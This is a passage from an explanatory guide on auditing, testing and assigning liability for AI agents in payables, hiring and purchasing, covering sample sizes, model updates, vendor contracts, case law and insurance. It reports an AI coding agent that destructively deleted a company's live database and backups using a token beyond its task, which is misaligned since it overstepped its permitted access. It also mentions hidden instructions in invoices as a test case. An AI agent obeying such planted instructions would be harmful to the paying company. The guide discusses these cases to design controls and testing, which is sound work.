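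PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, allows an auditor to test an automated control once and, in later years, conclude that it still works without repeating the tests. Under this approach, called benchmarking, the auditor has to verify that the control hasn't changed, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective.

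Even a fixed rule can stop working without any change to its code. Somebody may edit the tolerance or the list of approved suppliers, or the rule may receive data its designer didn't expect. The PCAOB describes a control that assumes all amounts are positive and fails once credits appear. A gate that holds anything above €5,000 would let through a credit note for −€20,000, because every negative number is below the limit. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline from time to time.

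Changing the agent's model doesn't affect the gate's baseline, as long as the gate takes its figures from the order and delivery records and not from the model.

### Why a model needs more

Yan's repeated runs showed that a model's output can vary even when the input doesn't. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same invoice would be hard to test with a few cases, because nobody can list the rules it follows. If it reads one invoice layout correctly, it may still misread another.

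The vendor can also change the model. The PCAOB considers purchased software especially suitable for benchmarking when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but Uniqus Consultech warns that the model's behaviour may change while the connection to it looks the same. Auditors can't rely on last year's tests of a control unless they can verify that it hasn't changed.

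KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on the firm's work with finance leaders, reports that they find it hard to design controls for output that isn't repeatable. Some early adopters have AI write code instead. For example, AI could write a program that converts a number of boxes into a number of bearings, and an accountant would test it before use. An auditor could then benchmark the program like any other. The code might still make the same error every time. It also couldn't read an unfamiliar invoice, so a payables agent would need a model for part of its work.

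### How many clean cases

If a model gets a share r of cases wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 per cent, 45 cases would all be correct just under 10 per cent of the time. A tester who finds no errors in 45 cases can therefore say with 90 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is

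n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 90% confidence | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,151 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), a guide to auditing US federal agencies, gives an example of a control test with a sample size of 45, a number familiar to auditors. A company with 10,000 invoices a month could pass this test even if nearly 500 of them were wrong. GAO issued a revised edition of the manual in June 2026.

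The formula works only if the tester finds no errors. With one error in 45 cases, the tester can rule out only error rates above about 8.4 per cent. To allow for one error and still rule out rates above 5 per cent, the tester must plan for 77 cases from the start. GAO advises against enlarging a sample later unless the auditor planned to. A tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad controls.

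The tester also has to define what counts as an error before testing. In GAO's example for cash payments, an error is an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. For an agent, "coded to the wrong account" and "paid without approval" should be tested separately, because the company can accept far more coding errors than unapproved payments. All the cases should come from the same version of the model. If the model's vendor updates it halfway through a test of 230 invoices and the tester finds no errors, each version has passed on only 115.

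Outside accounts payable, what counts as an error is often unclear. An order that proved too large may have been sensible at the time, and there is no agreed answer to which applicant should rank 41st. For an ordering agent, testers can count how often it broke its limits and compare costs over past seasons. For a hiring agent, they need the group comparisons and paired CVs described earlier.

### What a random sample misses

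If one of a month's 10,000 invoices lists a fraudster's bank account, a random sample of 230 has a 2.3 per cent chance of including it. Large invoices are just as easy to miss, because the sampling method GAO describes for control tests does not take account of transaction amounts. If five of the month's invoices exceed €500,000, the sample has only about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them.

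Monetary unit sampling deals with this by giving every euro, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. If the other invoices average €500, a sample of 230 would almost certainly include all five large ones. The company could also check every invoice above a set amount.

Deliberate errors are harder to find because somebody has made them look ordinary. Even if the sample includes a fraudster's invoice, the tester may compare it with a false order and pass it. And if no past invoice contained a hidden instruction, testing the agent on past invoices can't show how it would respond to one.

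Targeted tests use cases chosen or written to provoke errors. For an invoice agent, these might include a duplicate with one hyphen removed from its number, an amount in German format ("1.250" for 1,250), a credit note, a hidden instruction and a payment just above the limit. Uniqus recommends keeping a library of such cases with agreed answers, weighted towards large, rare and hostile cases and those that have caused failures before.

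Such tests are useful even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can't infer from error-free accounts that a control works. For example, a broken check for duplicate invoices would let no errors through in a year when no supplier sent a duplicate.

A targeted test can't replace the random sample, because results from hand-picked cases apply only to those cases. An agent that fails 2 of 60 hard cases doesn't necessarily get 3 per cent of ordinary invoices wrong. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee to predict what auditors will check.

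### Five ways to check a model

COSO lists five methods for validating AI. FEI's framework, written by controllers and chief accounting officers at large public companies, uses the first four. Both allow companies to combine the methods. KPMG describes such testing as still evolving.

The first is human review, which COSO describes as ranging from repeating all the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions. Reviewers miss errors and tend to follow the AI. Missed errors also increase the sample size needed for testing. If testers notice only 70 per cent of errors, they need 328 apparently clean cases, rather than 230, to rule out a 1 per cent error rate.

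Performance testing compares the AI's answers with known correct ones. If developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 500 invoices, the score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Uniqus therefore advises keeping a separate set of test cases that developers never see. The reference answers may also be wrong. If clerks coded software subscriptions to the wrong account for years, an agent that repeated the mistake would be marked correct.

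A company can also compare the agent's answers with those of a second model, which FEI calls an independent "challenger". How well this works depends on how independent the second model is. Suppose the agent and the second model each misread 200 of 10,000 invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 invoices, and the comparison will expose the agent's other 196 or so mistakes. If they make the same mistake on 100 invoices, the comparison will miss those 100.

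A second model from another vendor may still make some of the same errors as the first, such as misreading a blurred scan or unusual wording. The company can measure this overlap by running both models on its test cases and counting the errors they share. COSO also allows comparison with a fixed calculation, which is better wherever the result can be calculated.

Data monitoring looks for changes in the agent's results over time. In *AI for ICFR*, an article for the accounting firm Crowe, Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) say a sudden rise in exceptions can indicate a failing control, a configuration problem or a change in the data. They expect external auditors to ask whether management investigated such signs throughout the year. Monitoring is poor at finding errors that were there from the start. If an agent has missed a supplier's €40 discount since its first day, for example, the error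 won't show up as a change. FEI also warns that a model's performance can decline gradually without setting off an obvious alert.

Only COSO lists outside validation, which uses a reviewer with no stake in the project. But a report commissioned by the vendor can be out of date. If it covers the period to September 30 and the vendor updates the model in November, it provides no evidence about the version in use on December 31. When the gap after the period covered is significant, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more work, starting by asking management what has changed at the vendor.

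### Finding out that something has changed

A company can test only the changes it knows about. The table sets out the main kinds.

| Change | How the company learns of it | What to retest first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vendor's notice, or a routine check with fixed cases | The whole workflow |
| Prompt (the agent's instructions) | Its own approval record | The whole workflow |
| Threshold | Its own approval record | Cases that score between the old and new values |
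| Data source | Counts or totals that no longer agree with the source | Cases that use the changed data |

Retesting after a threshold change can be quick. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 changed the treatment of only 1,300 invoices, so testers could concentrate on those. Uniqus also describes gradual changes that nobody decides on, which happen when reviewers' corrections feed into the agent's memory and alter its behaviour. The company using the agent should define what may change in this way and repeat its tests on a schedule.

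To guard against unannounced updates, the company should lock the exact model version if the vendor allows it. Otherwise it can run the same 50 invoices every morning and compare the answers with stored ones. This check has about a 92 per cent chance of detecting an update that alters 5 per cent of answers, but only about a 40 per cent chance if the update alters 1 per cent. Repeating the check the next day adds little, because the invoices are the same. A model's answers can vary even without an update, so the company should investigate any difference before concluding that the model has changed.

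### One vendor update from notice to rollback

In this invented example, the vendor announces on January 11 that Model 4.1, which the invoice agent uses, will shut down on June 30. Model 4.2 will replace it.

The controller, who heads the accounting department, plans the switch for early May, away from the quarter-end close. For a US public company, mid-December would be even worse than quarter-end, because the auditor gives an opinion on controls as of year-end and a new control has to run long enough for the auditor to test it. The auditor may also need to test 4.1 for the months it was in use, so the company keeps the evidence.

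Before any testing, the controller writes down that version 4.2 must make no more wrong automatic postings than version 4.1, no new kinds of error and no wrong payment above €10,000. Uniqus advises setting such criteria in advance because people under deadline pressure will otherwise loosen them.

**Replay of past cases.** The company runs both versions on 3,000 past invoices that staff have checked and on 60 hard cases.

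| Result | Model 4.1 | Model 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted automatically, of 3,000 | 2,250 | 2,460 |
| Posted wrongly | 5 | 9 |
| Hard cases failed, of 60 | 3 | 2 |

Model 4.2 does better on the hard cases, but one of its two failures is new. It reads a credit note for €18,000 as a bill. It also gives higher confidence scores, so more invoices pass the 0.95 threshold, including more wrong ones. The company raises the threshold to 0.97 and adds a fixed rule that sends all credit notes to staff. It chose these changes using the replayed cases, so it tests them on another 1,000 invoices that the developers haven't seen. Model 4.2 meets all three criteria in this test.

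Replay can't cover everything an agent does. If version 4.2 asks a supplier a question that 4.1 never asked, there is no past reply to give it. The same problem arises with an agent that places orders, because nobody knows how the supplier would have responded to a different order.

Throughout April, versions 4.1 and 4.2 run side by side on the live invoices, but 4.2 can't post entries, pay suppliers or send emails. The versions disagree on 180 of 10,000 invoices. Staff find that 4.2 is right on 110 of these, 4.1 on 50 and neither on 20. None of 4.2's 70 mistakes is a new kind of error or would have caused a wrong payment above €10,000. Staff save time by focusing on the disagreements, since only these can show which version is better. They also check a random 200 of the other 9,820 invoices in case both versions are wrong in the same way.

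In a COSO example, an expense-monitoring model can't return to use after retraining until both the control owner and the reviewers have signed off. The company follows the same rule here and attaches the test results, including the failed credit note, to the approval.

After the company switches to version 4.2 on May 4, staff sample automatic postings more closely, checking 230 chosen at random over the next two weeks. If all are correct, the company can be 90 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Even if the true rate is only 0.2 per cent, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The company therefore decides beforehand to investigate if staff find a small coding error, but to return to version 4.1 immediately if they find a payment to the wrong account.

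**Rollback.** The company can return to 4.1 until that version shuts down on June 30, eight weeks after the switch. If the company had waited until late June to switch, it would have had almost no time to find a fault and go back. After June 30, it can only narrow the agent's authority or use the manual procedure. Returning to 4.1 doesn't reverse entries 4.2 has already posted, but staff can find them because each decision record includes the model version.

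A smaller company may not have the resources to carry out every step for every change. For the first month, it could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, so a mistake in testing would do less harm.

### A range instead of pass or fail

COSO suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" because generative AI doesn't give the same output every time. A company would set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and how often the model changes, instead of using a single pass mark. COSO presents this as a possible future approach, not a rule.

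The idea has some precedent, since the PCAOB already accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. At a threshold of 0.95, the agent in the earlier example posted 15 of 7,500 invoices wrongly, and a department of careful clerks might do no better. If a single error counted as failure, nearly every control that depends on judgement would fail every month.

The main objection to an error rate is that it gives every error the same weight. The 15 wrong postings could be 15 freight charges in the wrong account, or 14 freight charges and a €400,000 payment to a fraudster. Either way, the rate is 0.2 per cent. Uniqus therefore recommends weighting errors by materiality instead of counting them.

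The PCAOB requires auditors to judge the severity of a control weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and by how large that misstatement could be. Severity doesn't depend on an error rate or on whether a misstatement has occurred. If a payment to a fraudster fails only because the bank rejects the account number, the controls may still have a serious weakness, even if the month's accuracy stayed within its range.

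This objection is decisive for some actions. Ranges suit frequent, small errors that staff can reverse, such as miscoded freight. But a single payment above the limit, to an unconfirmed bank account or without a required approval should count as a failure. The company can reasonably demand zero such payments because the gate, not the model, enforces these limits. If one goes through, the gate's rule or data was wrong, or something bypassed the gate.

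The company also has to be able to check that the error rate is within the range. It takes 1,151 cases without an error to confirm with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 per cent. A company that checks 200 invoices a month would find no errors 13 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 1 per cent. It can combine samples from several months only if the agent hasn't changed in between.

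When a result falls outside its range, KPMG advises companies to consider whether the problem points to a control deficiency. Correcting the agent's instructions may prevent the next bad payment, but management still has to determine whether the control was working when the last one was made. Other agents that use the same model or data may have the same fault, and Uniqus recommends assessing such failures together.

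## Deciding who answers for an agent's mistake

Suppose an invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a false email, and the company pays €60,000 to a fraudster. Someone at the company has to explain what went wrong and fix it. Contracts and insurance determine whether anyone else will bear part of the loss. The real supplier has received nothing and can normally still demand its €60,000, whatever the company agreed with its software vendor.

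These questions can have different answers. The payables manager may be accountable for the process without owing anyone money, and the vendor may owe the company a refund but have no duty to the supplier.

### Roles inside the company

KPMG suggests asking who can create, deploy or change agents, and who tracks the AI that vendors use. The table divides the work for one payables agent.

| Role | Answers for | Needs |
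|---|---|---|
| Process owner (payables manager) | The overall result, including any step that nobody else covers | Authority to stop the agent |
| Configurer (finance systems analyst) | Whether the live permissions and limits match the approved ones | A written specification |
| Approver (treasury clerk) | The specific checks the approval calls for | Time, the source documents and freedom to refuse |
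| Vendor | What the contract promises | Prompt reports of faults |
| Internal audit | Sound testing of the controls, and reporting what it finds | Access to the logs, and independence from payables |

If the specification barred the agent from editing bank details but the analyst left that permission on, the analyst made the mistake. If the payables manager approved the permission because it would save staff time, the decision was the manager's. In both cases the manager answers for the outcome, because one person has to make sure the parts work together. Internal auditors can point out the weakness but shouldn't design the new control, because they would later have to test their own work.

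A small company may have to let one person own the agent, configure it and give approvals, which removes the separation of duties. It could then ask a director or an outside accountant to approve changes to the agent's permissions.

### What an approver can answer for

Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has an agent that groups approved invoices into payment batches. In its first five weeks of live use, the agent built 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A person or a separate system still has to approve each release.

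The average batch therefore held 171 payments worth about $1.4 million. A clerk who spent one minute on each payment would need almost three hours per batch. With ten minutes for the whole batch, the clerk would have 3.5 seconds per payment, which is too short to check an invoice against an order. PYMNTS doesn't report how long Coupa's customers take to review a batch.

An approver in that position can reasonably answer for whether the batch total agrees with the approved invoices. The company shouldn't hold them solely responsible for a false invoice among the 171, because it gave them neither the time nor the documents to find it. The manager who designed the approval has to answer for that lack of time and documents. But an approver with no responsibility may sign anything, so the company should write down what each signature confirms.

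Blaming the last person to act can also leave the cause in place. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several severe outages of Amazon's retail website in one week of March 2026. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the company had only disciplined the engineer, the next person to ask the agent could have received the same advice.

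### What a vendor's assurance reports cover

Customers usually can't inspect a vendor's controls, so the vendor pays an independent accountant to examine them and write a SOC report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. SOC 1 is usually more relevant for a payables agent, though KPMG notes that SOC 2 may support some general IT controls.

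The conclusions in a SOC 1 report also depend on the customer doing certain things, known as complementary user entity controls. For example, the accountant may find that the software applies its matching tolerance correctly, assuming that each customer sets a sensible tolerance and reviews changes to it. If a customer never reviews the tolerance, the vendor's control can work correctly while the customer pays wrong invoices. KPMG expects companies to depend more on these controls, which people carry out, as vendors build AI into their products.

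The report may not cover the agent. KPMG recommends checking whether the report has control objectives for the agent or covers it only under broader objectives for the whole accounting system. An objective such as "the system processes invoices accurately" could have been written before the agent was added. The vendor may also use another company's model and leave that company's controls out of the report, in which case the customer may need a second report to cover them.

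An AI certificate might show that the vendor has a procedure for assessing AI risks. This is useful when choosing a vendor, but it is not evidence that the agent matches a particular customer's invoices correctly. A customer should check what the certifier examined, and against which standard, before relying on the certificate.

### Indemnities, updates and logs

Suppose the company pays its vendor €40,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Even if the vendor accepts full blame for the €60,000 payment, the company bears €20,000 of it. If the vendor's indemnity (its promise to cover certain losses) applies only to claims by outsiders, the company may recover nothing for money it sent to the fraudster. The vendor could also refuse to pay if the company had switched on a permission against the vendor's advice.

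The contract should require notice of model changes, and of new features the vendor plans to switch on by default, far enough ahead to allow testing. Thirty days would not have been enough for the replacement of Model 4.1 in the earlier example, because running the two versions side by side took a month on its own. A right to stay on the old version for a while is as important as the notice.

The company needs access to logs to use its other rights, because without the logs it may be unable to show that the vendor's update caused the error. The contract should state which logs the vendor keeps, how quickly it must hand them over and whether the company can still get them after the contract ends. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guidance on new European rules, also recommends reviewing terms on indemnities, updates and information sharing.

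A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still set the agent's daily payment limit low enough that it could absorb the loss from a mistake without the vendor's help.

### Whether a company can blame the machine

Air Canada tried this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website said passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

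Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada never explained how it worked. Moffatt won by showing that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with records of careful testing might do better under the same rule. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it failed to produce, and the tribunal gave them no weight.

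The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

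Suppose a retailer's ordering agent wrongly cancels a small supplier's contract, and the supplier sues in California. State law bars the retailer from arguing in its defence that the agent acted on its own, but the retailer can present evidence that a faulty update from the agent's vendor contributed. The supplier still has to prove its claim, because the law removes one defence and doesn't create a new right to sue. In hiring, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the vendor is liable too.

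### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring the injured person to prove carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by December 9 of that year. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had done so and twelve had draft legislation.

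The directive will do little for the victims of most payables or hiring errors. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes at all. A company that paid a fraudster therefore can't claim its €60,000 back, and an applicant can't claim merely for missing out on a job. Claims under contract or other national law remain possible.

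The rules matter more when an agent buys goods. Suppose the retailer's agent moves its heater order to a manufacturer outside the EU, and a faulty heater sets fire to a customer's kitchen. The importer is liable as well as the manufacturer, and a retailer that buys directly from the manufacturer may be the importer. A retailer that isn't the importer can still be liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the retailer doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. Recording where each batch came from is more important when an agent frequently switches suppliers.

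The retailer can't use its terms of sale to escape this liability, though it can seek repayment from other liable companies after it compensates the customer. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

### Insurers' exclusions

Many older business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes. Insurers have begun to change this. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the exclusions remove cover under general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury,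 depending on which one the insurer uses.

A payment to a fraudster is none of these, so the ISO forms would probably make no difference to it. They could matter for the kitchen fire if the insurer argued that the damage arose from the agent's choice of supplier.

The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and breaches of fiduciary duty. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes the exclusion as applying to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It could apply if shareholders sued a company's directors for failing to supervise a payables agent.

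It is unclear how many companies these exclusions affect. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the ISO forms and told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 3, 2026), an article by the law firm Stewarts, reports that AI exclusions are not yet widespread in cyber policies. It considers cover less certain for the company whose agent causes the damage than for the victim. That company's cyber policy may pay only if the event meets the policy's definition of a "system failure".

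Some insurers now sell cover for AI errors. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to offer US small and medium-sized businesses a policy that can cover misdirected transactions and claims of algorithmic discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant to apply when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. A company may find it hard to show that its agent exceeded its authority if it never wrote down what the agent was allowed to do.

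### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental companies. The failure began with excessive permissions, which agents in payables, hiring or purchasing could also have.

In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to a test environment. A token with broad permissions let it reach the live system. Railway, the cloud provider, deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The recent backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

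The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier and began to rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while its customers worked by hand. Jacobs describes the data from those months as permanently lost, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. None of these reports gives the financial cost.

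Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* notes that others did not rule out user error. Railway's design and user error may both have contributed. PocketOS could review who gave the agent access to live systems and seek compensation under its contracts with Cursor and Railway. The rental companies would turn to PocketOS first because they had bought their software from it.

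### After an error

Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, and stopping an agent after an error mainly prevents the next one. IANS recommends preparing a response plan before the agent starts work. For the €60,000 payment, the plan might run as follows:

1. **Stop the agent.** The control gate holds all its proposals, and staff switch to the manual procedure. Any employee who suspects a fault should be able to do this, since a false alarm costs only a few hours.
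2. **Revoke its access.** An administrator disables the agent's login, keys and unused tokens, and saves the logs and current settings before anyone changes them.
3. **Find every affected case.** Staff search for the cause, not only for this supplier. If the agent changed the bank details of 14 suppliers, someone telephones all 14.
4. **Reverse what can be reversed.** The bank needs a call as soon as the company discovers the payment, before the search for other cases has finished.
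5. **Notify those affected.** These include the supplier, the vendor, the insurer and, if the accounts may be wrong, the auditor. Insurance policies and vendor contracts may set deadlines for this.
6. **Correct the control.** The configurer removes the permission, someone else tests the change, and the process owner restarts the agent with lower limits.

How much the company can reverse depends on what the agent did.

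| | Payment | Job application | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose help the company needs | The bank's, and often the recipient's | Nobody's, while the job is open | The supplier's, once it has accepted |
| Time available | Hours or days | Until someone else accepts the job | Until the supplier buys parts or starts production |
| What may remain lost | The whole payment | The job, for the rejected applicant | A cancellation charge or unwanted stock |

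Payments leave the least time to correct a mistake. ACH is the main US network for payments between bank accounts. Companies have 48 hours to cancel an ACH transfer and five days to start a reversal, according to Kim, finance chief of the payables software company Ottimate, in *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*. Companies should confirm these deadlines with their own banks. Even if a company meets them, a fraudster may empty the account before the reversal arrives.

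If a hiring agent misreads two-column CVs and rejects 30 people, the employer can pause hiring for the job and have a recruiter read all 30 CVs the same day. Once someone else has taken the job, the employer can only invite those applicants to apply for the next one, and may still be liable to them.

To cancel an order, the retailer has to negotiate with the supplier. If the retailer finds the mistake before the supplier has bought parts for the extra 500 heaters, the supplier may agree to drop them without charge. Once the heaters are assembled, it may insist on the full €20,000. The retailer could then ask for delivery the following autumn, so that the supplier keeps the sale and the retailer has another winter to sell the heaters.
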